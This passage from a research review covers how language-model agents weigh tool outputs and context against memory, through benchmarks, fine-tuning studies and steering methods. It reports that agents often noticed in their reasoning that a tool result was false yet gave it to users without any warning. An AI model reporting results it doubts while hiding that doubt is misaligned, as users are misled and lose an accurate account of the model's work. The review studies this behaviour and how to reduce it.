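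The models adopted false answers more often from the code executor than from the user. Trusting an interpreter more than a user is sensible, but the wording of the prompt may explain much of the gap. The system prompt for the code executor included "Use the tool to solve the problem". The search prompt only mentioned that a tool was available, and with that prompt the models adopted false answers about equally often from the tool (75.4 percent) and the user (77.4 percent).

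### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

Agents often questioned a false result in their reasoning and then reported it anyway. In runs where Qwen3-235B-Think gave a plausible but false calculation result as its answer, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96.0 percent and the correct value in 64.2 percent, but it warned the user in only 6.9 percent. In 355 such runs, Qwen3-30B-Think mentioned the correct value in 73.0 percent and never warned the user.

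Another model labelled these reasoning texts and also counted remarks about rounding or formatting as conflicts. The figures for the correct value are better evidence, although a model can write a number without treating it as correct. The two GPT models that Yang and colleagues examined mentioned conflicts in only 4 to 15 percent of cases, but OpenAI provides summaries of their reasoning instead of the full text, so some mentions may be missing.

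Across search and arithmetic, 4.2 percent of the answers that contained false content included a warning. Muse Glimmer wrote most of those warnings, and without it the share falls to 1.5 percent. The prompts fixed only the last line of the reply, so the models could have added a warning before it. Claude Opus 4.6 also gave no warning when it reported 491, but it had rejected the tool's false result instead of adopting it.

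In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) found the same in five small open models. Two people read 120 replies that the models had written after receiving a false tool result, and none of the replies acknowledged a disagreement. Even when a model words its replies cautiously, it may not act on its doubt. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B hedged more in the runs that it went on to get wrong.

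### One wrong result among honest ones

Agents do much better when only one result is false. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at ICML 2026, took runs in which agents had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, altered one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. This produced 3,175 altered runs with three models, and the agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5 percent of the judged runs. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 percent of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71 to 78 percent.

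In 54.8 percent of the judged runs, or about five in every eight recoveries, the agent answered correctly without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence but usually missed false evidence that read well. Some may therefore have recovered without detecting the error, because a later search returned the right passage or they remembered the answer. The test also used only questions that the agent had already answered correctly once.

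Zhang and colleagues compared isolated and persistent errors, also on HotpotQA. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the words matched the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with correct search results and 22.3 with none. It scored 39.1 when only its first search led to the wrong page. When every search returned the wrong text, it scored 4.7, far worse than with no results. A calculator with errors of about 10 percent had a similar effect on word problems. The model's accuracy was 83 percent with a correct calculator, 52 percent without one and 14 percent with the faulty one.

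GPT-4o scored 52.7 without search results and 2.8 with wrong ones. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that it accepted the wrong results. It used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, so it may have kept searching for a better page until it ran out of steps, when answering from memory would have worked better.

### A specialised tool that small models almost always followed

Following a tool can also produce avoidable errors even when it is the best policy on average. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, asked agents to sort research papers into 40 subjects. The agents could consult a graph neural network, a model that classifies an item partly by its links to other items, here citations between papers. The network had no planted errors, but it was often wrong.

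An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the network for 97.6 to 99.2 percent of papers, depending on how often linked papers shared a subject. The 1.5-billion-parameter version agreed with the network about 60 percent of the time, and the 3-billion-parameter version agreed 97 percent of the time. Wang and Vemuri call the agent a "parrot". They calculate that picking the best of several methods for each paper in hindsight would have raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's accuracy by 12 to 22 points.

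But an agent doesn't have hindsight, and in every group the network was more accurate than the agent working without it. The network classified 30 to 71 percent of papers correctly, compared with 16 to 42 percent for the agent alone. The method that beat the network on one group looked up the subjects of neighbouring papers, and the agent with the network had no tool for that. Agents built on Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B followed the network for only 53 and 60 percent of papers, and they classified 32 and 36 percent correctly, compared with 49 percent for the network.

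More seriously, the agent didn't check the network's prediction. It could also request a score meant to flag papers that the network had probably misclassified, but in 83 percent of cases the agent based on Qwen2.5-7B made a single call, read the predicted subject and never asked for the score.

### Prompts, labels and training that encourage checking

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompt. The "compare" instruction was to weigh the tool's result against the model's existing knowledge. The "verify" instruction was to run one different check if the two conflicted, and the "disclose" instruction was to report any conflict to the user. Each cell gives accuracy when the tool's results were correct, then the rate at which models adopted plausible false results. Both figures are percentages averaged over six models.

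| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2 / 75.4 | 90.9 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 | 93.3 / 72.0 |
| Sub-agent | 68.1 / 39.0 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 66.4 / 38.0 |
| Code executor | 99.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

The instruction to compare also made some models reject correct results. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7 to 71.5 percent. The instruction to verify barely lowered accuracy. The search test probably understates its value, because every further search returned the same false answer, while a second search on the real web would often find a correct page. In arithmetic, where a model can work out the answer another way, the instruction to verify cut GPT-5.4-nano's rate of adopting false results from 60.4 to 31.3 percent.

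Labels on the search results helped less. Labelling the results low-reliability reduced adoption of the false claims from 75.4 to 70.3 percent, and labelling them high-reliability left it at 74.9 percent. The models adopted claims labelled as from Reuters about as often as those labelled as from Reddit. All of these prompts told the model to consider the labels, and without that instruction the labels had no clear effect. All the relevant results made the same false claim, so the models had no better-rated answer to choose.

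Further training had mixed results. Teaching Qwen3-30B to prefer replies that resisted false results lowered its adoption rate from 83.1 to 78.4 percent, but also lowered its accuracy with correct results from 92.8 to 91.1 percent. Training GPT-OSS-20B on successful runs raised its adoption rate from 68.8 to 78.6 percent and lowered its accuracy with correct results from 94.5 to 85.6 percent, even though some of the runs showed a model resisting a false result. These training sets contained only a few hundred examples, so larger ones might work better.

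Activation steering changes a model's activations while it writes, without retraining it. Mild steering reduced how often Qwen3-30B adopted false calculations from 58 to 45 percent and didn't affect its accuracy when the calculations were correct. At four times that strength, it adopted only 3 percent of false calculations, but it solved only 10 percent of problems when the tool was right.

Varlamov and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure this trade-off by giving each model both correct and false tool results. Four small instruction-trained models kept a correct answer after receiving a false result in 6.5 to 17.1 percent of cases, and replaced a wrong answer with a correct result in 86.0 to 93.1 percent. Warning Llama 3.1 8B that the tool might be unreliable raised the share of correct answers it kept by 13 percentage points. But it also followed correct results 7 points less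 often, and abstained 61 points less often when the tool reported an error. An instruction to withhold the answer and flag the disagreement cut the model's use of correct results from 88 to 24 percent.

A caution attached to the result itself can have a larger effect. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, collected cases in which using a tool had led a confident model to abandon a correct answer, then showed three models the misleading clue again in different wordings. On average, the clue changed the answer in 49.8 percent of cases when it was presented as tool output, and in 19.1 percent when it came with a caution that limited its authority. Ordinary questions would produce lower rates, because the researchers selected cases in which the model had already failed.

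Warning a model about false tool results may not be enough, even when it has better evidence. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) showed a vision model pictures of objects and text from a supposed detection tool. When the tool reported that the object was absent, the model assigned an average probability of 14 percent to the object being visible, compared with 99 percent when the tool agreed with the picture. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised the probability only to 46 percent.

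### What tips the balance

The same model can ignore one tool and too readily adopt false results from another. gpt-oss-120b adopted 77.2 percent of the plausible false search answers and 58.0 percent of the plausible false calculations, but it almost never called the planted solution command in AppWorld. Much of this contrast probably arises because a search result or calculation answers a question the agent has just asked, whereas the agent had to recognise for itself that the solution command mattered.

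Instructions also affect how much agents rely on their tools. The arithmetic prompt told agents to use the tool, and agents in the chemistry study opened nearly every report once the prompt told them to answer from it. A model's own knowledge tends to reduce this reliance. Agents adopted false claims in 24.0 percent of cases when the claims were about papers older than their training data, and in 55.4 percent when the papers were newer. Claude Opus 5.5, which remembered many of the answers missing from its search index, usually gave an answer even after the tool had refused.

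Model size doesn't have a consistent effect. In Yang and colleagues' tests, larger models generally adopted fewer false results, but the larger Qwen models followed the graph network more closely than the smaller ones did. In Varlamov and colleagues' benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B kept 21 percent of its correct answers when the tool returned false results, slightly more than the smaller models. But Llama abstained in only 44 percent of cases when the tool reported an error, compared with 74 to 99 percent for the smaller models.

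Whether accepting a tool's result counts as over-reliance also depends on the test. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 59 percent of the altered search results, which counted as an error, and followed Zhang and Li's reversed gene data in 52 percent of runs, which counted as a success. Training that made Sonnet less likely to accept any tool result would improve its score on the search test and lower it on the gene test.

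## Fine-tuning that first raises and then lowers reliance on context

Training can also unintentionally change how much a model relies on its context. Instruction fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, trains a model on requests paired with good replies. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that this training made models rely more on context at first, as one would expect, since many of the requests come with a passage. As training continued, the models drifted back towards answering from memory, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks kept improving.

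The study, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, used three small open models of that time: Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B. The researchers fine-tuned them on three public collections of instructions, called TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. Every 50 training steps, they tested the models with text that contradicted well-known facts or phrases:

- biographies of 500 real people with details swapped, such as one in which Enrico Fermi painted the Mona Lisa
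- 400 questions about invented world events, such as an earthquake in 2030 after which Afghanistan moved its capital from Kabul to Herat
- requests to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow"

As Llama 2 was fine-tuned on TULU, the share of its answers that followed the passage about world events rose from 40 percent to almost 90, then gradually declined. On the sayings, the share rose from 40 to 70 percent before falling. Overall, the model's reliance on context rose from about 30 percent to 60, then fell to about 35. Its average score on four benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept rising long after reliance on context had peaked. The reading benchmark, SQuAD, did not reveal the decline because its passages are generally true.

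A model that refuses to credit Fermi with painting the Mona Lisa, even when the context does, has arguably improved. The sayings are better evidence of a fault, because the user asks for a particular word and the answer makes no factual claim. Adding "Answer the question based on the input context only" to the prompt did not prevent the decline in reliance on context either.

### Finding the examples responsible

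Reliance on context peaked well before the models had seen all the training data once, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause. Goyal and colleagues tested other explanations by changing Llama 2's fine-tuning data. Alpaca might have taught the model facts that contradicted the test passages, so they removed every example that named a country or its capital and tested the model on capitals. Its reliance on context still fell. Reliance also fell when they kept only the examples that came with a passage, about 30 percent of Alpaca, and even when they trained on SQuAD alone, where every passage contains the answer.

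The decline almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the passage. They measured this by perplexity, which is lower when the model finds a text easier to predict. For an answer *y* of *n* tokens and a request *x* without its passage, it is:

PPL(y | x) = exp[ −(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

If a passage reports that Emmy loved playing the violin and the question is which instrument she played, the model needs the passage because it has never heard of Emmy. Such examples are "context-critical". If the passage is about Einstein instead, the model may already know the answer, which makes the passage redundant. A passage can also be redundant for only part of a longer answer. When a model is trained to list a country's top goal scorers, it sees the correct first player before it predicts the second. That player's name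 may reveal the country, so the model may not need the passage to predict the second player.

The proposed cause works as follows:

1. At first, the model makes larger errors on the Emmy examples, so they drive most of the training and teach it to use passages.
2. Once it reads passages well, those errors become small.
3. Much of the remaining error comes from the Einstein examples, and the model can reduce it by relying more on memory.
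4. This habit extends to questions outside the training data, including those where the passage contradicts memory.

### A toy version of the theory

Goyal and colleagues proved that such a reversal can happen in a much simpler model, with one layer and a single attention mechanism. It reads three tokens, for example "Bangkok, Thailand, capital": an answer *c* supplied by the context, a subject *s*, and a relation *r*. The scores *z* for all possible answers are a weighted sum:

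z = α_c v(c) + α_s v(s) + α_r v(r)

Here v(c) is the support that the context gives each answer, v(s) is the support from what the model remembers about the subject, and the weights α are the shares of attention. In the main proof, fine-tuning changes only the attention. The theory then follows this ratio for a question on which context and memory conflict:

M_C = p(context answer) / [p(context answer) + p(remembered answer)]

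This ratio is one minus Longpre and colleagues' memorization ratio, calculated with probabilities instead of counts. It rises with the first training step and falls with the second.

A toy example with four training items shows why. Two are like Emmy's and two like Einstein's, and each has one right and one wrong answer. The passage supports the right answer with a strength of 3 in every item. Memory supports it with a strength *m* of 0 for Emmy and 5 for Einstein. If *a* is the share of attention on the passage, the log-odds of the right answer are 3a + m(1 − a). With *p* as the probability of the right answer, each item pushes attention towards the passage by:

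push = a(1 − a) · (1 − p) · (3 − m)

| Stage | Item | Attention on passage | Probability of right answer | Push per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Emmy | 50% | 82% | +0.137 |
| Start | Einstein | 50% | 98% | −0.009 |
| After one large step | Emmy | 98% | 95% | +0.003 |
| After one large step | Einstein | 92% | 96% | −0.006 |

At the start, the Emmy items have much more influence on training than the Einstein items. After the step, the model has little room to improve on the Emmy items, and it has become slightly less accurate on the Einstein items because it now pays less attention to memory. Training on the Einstein items therefore shifts attention back toward memory. For the passage about Fermi, with the same strengths of 3 and 5, M_C is 27 percent at the start and 91 percent when attention on the passage is 92 percent. If that attention later falls to 70 percent, M_C drops to 65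 percent.

The reversal depends on the model's memory supporting the right answer more strongly than the passage does. If the passage supported it more strongly, training on the Einstein items would also increase reliance on the passage. The proof also covers only two steps and needs a suitably large learning rate, so it does not establish what causes a gradual decline over hundreds of steps in a seven-billion-parameter model. The filtering experiment is better evidence for the cause of that decline.

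Two further results suggest why the decline could be worse with real training data. Examples that ask for a remembered fact without giving a passage make the model rely more on memory. And if training also changes what the model remembers, the model begins to memorise that Emmy played the violin, so it no longer needs her passage either.

### Remedies and their costs

Filtering out the redundant examples worked best, but it lowered benchmark scores. It is also hard to apply to many datasets, because they don't separate the passage from the request.

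Adding passages with changed facts should make the model rely less on memory, since memory then gives the wrong answer. When such passages equalled 10 percent of Alpaca's size, the model did much better on the altered biographies, which resemble the added passages, but no better on the sayings. Its SQuAD accuracy fell from 76 to 62 percent. A model that had only learned to follow passages should still do well on SQuAD, so the training may have partly taught it to avoid familiar answers. With TULU, the added passages made up only 1 percent of the data and had little effect.

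Goyal and colleagues also tried updating only the weights that direct attention, so that the model would memorise fewer new facts. This helped on the world events but not on the biographies or the sayings, and it could lower benchmark scores.

More training on passages can also weaken a model's other abilities. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, on tasks that depend on a passage. The model became more faithful to its passages, but its instruction-following scores fell by 37.9 percent.

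### How the mix of training text sets the balance

The balance between memory and context begins to form before instruction fine-tuning. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, which gave the researchers control over every fact.

When each document stated a fact once, the models learned to recall facts but not to use the context. When documents repeated facts in different words, the models learned both skills, but nearly always followed the context when it conflicted with memory. The researchers then made 1 percent of the details in the opening paragraphs wrong. As training progressed, the models came to prefer memory, which makes sense once memory is more reliable than the text. But they also got worse at using context about people they had never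 seen, and by the end answered only 31.5 percent of those questions correctly.

Making some people appear much more often than others, as in real text, raised that figure to 84.0 percent. The models followed memory for people they had read about often and the context for rare ones. The rare people seem to have kept the models practised at reading the context. Removing every repetition and error from training text could therefore make a model worse at choosing between memory and context, although these were very small models and artificial texts.

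Kim and colleagues also measured two real models before and after fine-tuning on TULU. The share of conflicts in which the model followed the context rose from 5 to 78 percent for Pythia 6.9B and from 39 to 72 percent for Olmo 7B. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Goyal and colleagues, because reliance on context could have peaked and then fallen between the two measurements. Goyal and colleagues' Llama 2 also ended slightly above where it began. But the net gain was far larger in Kim and colleagues' models, so the size of the later fall probably depends on the model and the test.

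Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, fine-tuned two copies of the same base model, one on examples with passages and one on examples without. On questions whose passages contradicted common knowledge, the copy trained with passages gave the passage's answer more often:

| Base model | Trained without passages | Trained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 75.1% |
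| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 71.0% |

The copy trained with passages did worse when it had to answer from memory. Training on a roughly even mix of examples with and without passages gave the most balanced single model, but keeping both copies and using the passage-trained one whenever a passage was available worked better. That rule suits reliable documents, but it would also send every false search result to the copy more likely to follow it.

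A model can also keep the ability to read its context but use it less in conversation. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, asked eight open models to find one sentence in a long, irrelevant text. Most did worse after instruction fine-tuning but recovered when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that label the user's and assistant's turns. Llama 2 13B recalled 92.1 percent of the key words with the template and 95.8 percent without it. The models paid less attention to text marked as the user's.

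Wang and colleagues suspect that training examples the model can answer without the user's text teach this habit, which agrees with Goyal and colleagues' account. They also found that common training collections contain few examples that depend on the context. But their test didn't include text that contradicted the model's memory, so it doesn't show that the chat template causes the decline in reliance on context when the two conflict.

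### The same problem in newer training methods

In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes its own answers while a larger teacher model corrects its choice of each token. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Qwen3-4B to answer questions about scientific papers. They then changed one fact in each paper so that the paper supported a different answer. The last column counts only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original paper.

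| Training | Correct on original paper | Correct on changed paper | Kept the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Teacher shown the key passage | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% |

Ordinary distillation made the model more accurate but less responsive to the evidence. After training, the student kept the original answer more often, by about 5 percentage points where its preference for that answer had been weakest before training and by 20 where it had been strongest. The study doesn't report whether responsiveness rose before it fell, but the problem is similar because, with only one paper per question, a student can do equally well in training by using the paper or by recalling the answer.

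The paired method trains the model on two versions of each paper with different answers, so it can't get both right from memory alone. It recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost on changed papers. Pointing the teacher to the key passage worked better, but someone has to mark that passage in every training example.

Reinforcement learning for search agents has a similar weakness when it rewards only correct answers or progress towards them. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often agents formed conclusions from memory and used search mainly to confirm them. Agents did this more often as they were trained with IGPO, an earlier method that rewards progress towards the right answer.

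Their alternative also rewards an agent when the search results affect its next step. For a step *a* of *n* tokens, a history *h* and search results *E*, the reward is:

s = (1/n) · [ log p(a | h, E) − log p(a | h, E hidden) ]

If the agent would have written the same thing without the results, *s* is close to zero. The table shows how each reward affected Qwen2.5-7B. The final column shows how closely the answers matched the correct ones.

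| Reward | Used supporting evidence | Used irrelevant evidence | Answer score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 37.2 |
| Effect of the evidence only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 43.0 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 50.4 |

Rewarding context sensitivity alone made the agent use more of both good and irrelevant evidence. To tell the two apart, it also needed a reward for correct answers. Even with both rewards, a convincing false page might still mislead it, because the search results in training were not deliberately false.

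Some search agents also issue fewer distinct queries as they train. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found this in agents trained with two existing methods. This is weaker evidence that agents come to rely more on memory, because an agent that has learned to write better queries may need fewer of them.

### Could demonstrations teach agents to ignore observations?

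The same account might explain why some agents ignore what their tools return, though this is conjecture. Developers often train agents on records of successful runs. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) explains that standard fine-tuning teaches the model to predict the expert's actions but not the tools' outputs. The outputs remain in the model's context, but they affect what it learns only if they help it predict the next action.

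Suppose the shopping agent learns from runs in which it looks up a price, finds it under the limit and places the order. Because the price never changes the plan, the agent can predict the order without reading it, just as it can answer the Einstein question without the passage. Other steps, such as copying a product number from the tool's reply, are like the Emmy question. Training could first teach the agent to read replies for such details and later reward it for continuing with the plan. It would then copy the product number correctly but still miss that the grinder costs 58 dollars.

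*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) offers some indirect support for the conjecture. Qwen3-32B learned more from demonstrations in which actions more often followed an inspection of the same file or folder, but an action can follow an observation without depending on it. Training on runs with misleading steps did not make Engländer and colleagues' coding agents use planted solutions more often, which is evidence against a simple version of the conjecture.

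A direct test of this pattern would change tool results at several stages of training. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) changed them only for agents that were already trained. When agents did not receive a record that should have decided whether they acted, they still acted in 46.5 to 53.5 percent of runs. When a record contradicted a condition for acting, the probability of action fell by 54.5 to 70 percentage points.

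If the conjecture is right, this response to contradictions should grow early in training and then shrink. Removing the steps that an agent can predict without the tool's reply should prevent the decline, and Guo and colleagues' measure could identify those steps. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already selects training questions for image-reading agents by whether the outcome depends on what a tool returns. If an agent's response to contradictions stayed low from the start, the conjecture would not explain it, and it would be more likely that the agent had never learned to check its plan against the results.

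## Training a model to follow its context or its memory on request

The fine-tuning that Goyal and colleagues studied changed the balance between memory and context as a side effect, but other researchers have tried to set that balance deliberately. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow an instruction about which source to use, then looked inside them for where the choice happens. In one of their examples, the model is asked for the capital of France after a passage that gives it as London. The right response is "London" if the instruction is to follow only the context, and "Paris" if the instruction is to ignore it.

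The study, presented at ICLR in 2025, measures success by pair accuracy. A question counts only if the model answers correctly under both instructions, so a model that always follows the passage gets half the prompts right but has a pair accuracy of zero. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B scored between 85 and 95 percent. Llama needed only 2,048 training examples. Without fine-tuning, it reached about 88 percent when the prompt included ten solved examples.

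The models did best when the passage stated the answer outright. Llama's accuracy fell sharply on arithmetic, where a passage might state that 5 equals 9 and the model then had to work out (5 + 1)/2. To follow such a passage, the model has to calculate with the new value, which is harder than copying a name.

### One direction in one layer

To find where the fine-tuned Llama chooses between its context and its memory, Minder and colleagues copied activations between two runs. The two prompts had the same passage and question but opposite instructions. Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last token was enough to switch the answer from "London" to "Paris" or back. Because the passage's answer remained improbable until after layer 24, they infer that the earlier layers record which source to use and the later ones fetch the answer from it.

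They then searched layer 16 for a single direction that carries the choice. An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a direction *u* works like one axis of that space. Training found the axis along which swapping the positions of two runs switched their answers. To steer the model by hand, the researchers set the position on this axis to a fixed value *k* and left the rest of the activation *h* alone:

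h′ = h − (u · h) u + k u

They steered the model towards the passage by setting the activation's position on the axis to *k* = 6, and towards its memory by setting it to *k* = −6. For example, steering towards the passage moves an activation from −2 to 6.

With the instruction removed from the prompt and the axis set by hand, the fine-tuned Llama had a pair accuracy of 83 percent, compared with 95 percent with the instruction. The same axis worked in the ordinary Llama assistant, which had never trained on the task, giving a pair accuracy of 73 percent, much higher than with a written instruction. The base model from which Meta made the assistant scored zero without examples, but with ten examples in its prompt it did better than the steered fine-tuned model. This suggests that fine-tuning taught Llama to use an axis it already had. Mistral and Gemma each had a similar axis.

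The direction doesn't indicate whether the model should follow its context or its memory. The passages in the test were false, so a user who wanted the truth would have chosen memory every time. Minder and colleagues leave it to future work to have the model choose for itself.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found such a direction without fine-tuning. They averaged a model's activations on questions alone, subtracted the average on the same questions with contradicting passages, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it answered. The table gives results for both methods, in percent, on Longpre and colleagues' name-swapped passages.

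| Model | From memory: unsteered | Minder | Lou | From the passage: unsteered | Minder | Lou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 46.1 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 | 58.6 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 60.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2 | 52.1 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 54.6 | 60.2 |

Steering also lowered accuracy when no passage conflicted with the model's memory. On questions that Llama otherwise answered perfectly, accuracy fell to between 81 and 98 percent when steering towards memory, depending on the question set, and to between 86 and 92 percent when steering towards context. Steering therefore did more than switch the model between sources.

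Lou and colleagues also steered models towards context on more practical tasks. On RGB, a test whose documents contain deliberate errors, Llama's score rose from 62 to 82 percent, but the test gives credit for using those documents. On CRAG, where retrieved pages can be long, outdated or only partly relevant, its score rose from 23.7 to 25.8 percent.

### Ranking the sources in advance

An earlier study tried to build the choice into the model. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, wanted a model to put a relevant passage first, its own memory second and an irrelevant passage last. They fine-tuned Google's T5 and PaLM models on a mix of four kinds of example, each with its own target answer:

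| Passage in the training example | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|
| Contains the answer | The correct answer, marked "from context" |
| Altered to support another answer | The altered answer, marked "from context" |
| Does not contain the answer | The model's own earlier answer, marked "irrelevant context" |
| None | The model's own earlier answer, marked "empty context" |

The altered passages teach the model to follow the text even when it contradicts the model's memory, and the irrelevant passages teach it not to copy a phrase just because the topic matches. For the irrelevant passages, the training target is the model's own earlier answer, even when that answer is wrong. Training on the correct answer in those cases would require the model to produce facts found in neither the passage nor its memory, and would teach it that passages are unreliable.

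The largest PaLM model followed altered passages 24 times as often after this training as after ordinary fine-tuning, and avoided copying from irrelevant passages 6 times as often. Cleaner data helped even without altered passages. When Li and colleagues trained a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model without them and without the question set that had the least reliable passages, it followed 52 percent of altered passages in testing, compared with 15 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The models also didn't seem to memorize the false facts during training, because they gave the altered answers about as rarely as before when asked without a passage.

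But a passage counts as "relevant" in this scheme if it supports an answer, even a false one. In one example, an altered passage puts Roger Waters and David Gilmour in the Rolling Stones. The trained model answers the Rolling Stones, while the untrained one correctly answers Pink Floyd. The researchers suggest ranking several sources by trustworthiness and placing some below the model's memory, but someone would still have to supply the ranking.

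### Amplifying the difference a passage makes

Context-aware decoding leaves the model's weights alone and changes how the software picks each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model with and without the passage and favour whatever the passage made more likely. For a question *x*, a passage *c* and a candidate token *y*, the new probability is proportional to:

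p(y | x, c) · [ p(y | x, c) / p(y | x) ]^α

When α is 0, this is ordinary decoding. Suppose the shopping agent's model has only two candidate prices for the coffee grinder. It strongly remembers 45 dollars, and the shop's page, which says 58, moves it only part of the way. With α at 1, the calculation is:

| Price | Without the page | With the page | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
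| 45 dollars | 90% | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4 | 20% |
| 58 dollars | 10% | 40% | 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6 | 80% |

Ordinary decoding would most likely answer 45, and the adjusted version answers 58. Now suppose the grinder still costs 45 dollars and a faulty page lists it at 4.50. If the model assigns the same probabilities as before, it correctly favors the remembered price, but the formula turns a 60 percent probability for the correct price into an 80 percent probability for the wrong one.

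When passages had swapped names, LLaMA 30B took its answer from the passage 37.7 percent of the time with the method, up from 9.6 percent without it. Shi and colleagues count these answers as successes, although the passages are false. On unaltered passages, the method raised LLaMA's accuracy from 23.8 to 34.0 percent. FLAN-T5 11B, which had already learned to use passages in fine-tuning, gained 4 points on the altered passages and lost 3 on the unaltered ones.

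The second run takes less computation than the first because it leaves out the passage. The formula in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) puts the added computation at about 13 percent for a passage of 1,000 tokens with 150 tokens of question and answer.

### Silencing memory and rewarding faithfulness

Another approach weakens the model's memory. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, and interpretability research suggests that these networks hold much of what the model knows about the world. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, found that in Llama 3 8B, certain middle and late ones were more active when the model's answer contradicted an accurate document. They switched off the networks in eight layers, then fine-tuned the model to answer from documents. One part of the fine-tuning penalises the model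 unless the document makes the correct answer more probable by a margin γ:

penalty = max(0, γ − log p(y | x, c) + log p(y | x))

The test used questions where the model's memory was consistently wrong and the document was right. The table gives averages over six question sets.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Gave the document's answer | Gave the remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% | 10.9% |
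| Networks switched off | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Either step alone achieves nearly the whole gain, so the case for doing both is weak. Fine-tuning on Li and colleagues' mix of examples also came close, with averages of 69.2 and 6.9 percent. The penalty is flawed because the model can reduce it either by using the document better or by getting worse at answering without it. The model does seem to have gotten worse to some extent, since after training it gave correct answers extremely low probability when it had no document. That would be a serious defect in an agent whose search fails.

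Reinforcement learning can directly reward a model for being faithful to the passage. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generated short questions whose answers software could check and used fixed rules to reward the model. The trained model was more faithful on 11 tasks and outperformed GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1.

Some later methods check the reasoning as well as the answer. In *GRACE* (2026), rewarding a small Qwen3 model only for its task score raised that score but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6, as judged by another model. Adding a reward for each faithful step improved both. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which software compares each sentence of reasoning with the context, cuts the text at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue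 from there.

If the passage is false, a sentence that repeats its error will pass a check for whether the passage supports it. A sentence that correctly objects from memory may fail, because nothing in the passage supports it. A developer who trains an agent with this check could therefore be training it to stop raising doubts that the user should hear.

### One benchmark, scored in opposite ways

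ConFiQA, a benchmark of passages with false claims, shows how training for faithfulness affects a model's answers when the text is wrong. On its simplest questions, the unmodified Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer 26 percent of the time and the remembered answer 39 percent. With ParamMute, the figures were 81 and 4 percent. Huang and colleagues count this as an improvement in faithfulness. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses questions from the same benchmark but counts following the false passage as an error.

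That study's method, Knowledgeable-R1, rewards correct answers from either source. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble teaching a model to resist a false passage, because it works by comparing sampled answers with each other. Each answer's reward *R* becomes an advantage:

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the model follows the false passage in every sample, all the rewards are 0 and no answer stands out. Knowledgeable-R1 also has the model answer the question without the passage, and adds those answers to the comparison:

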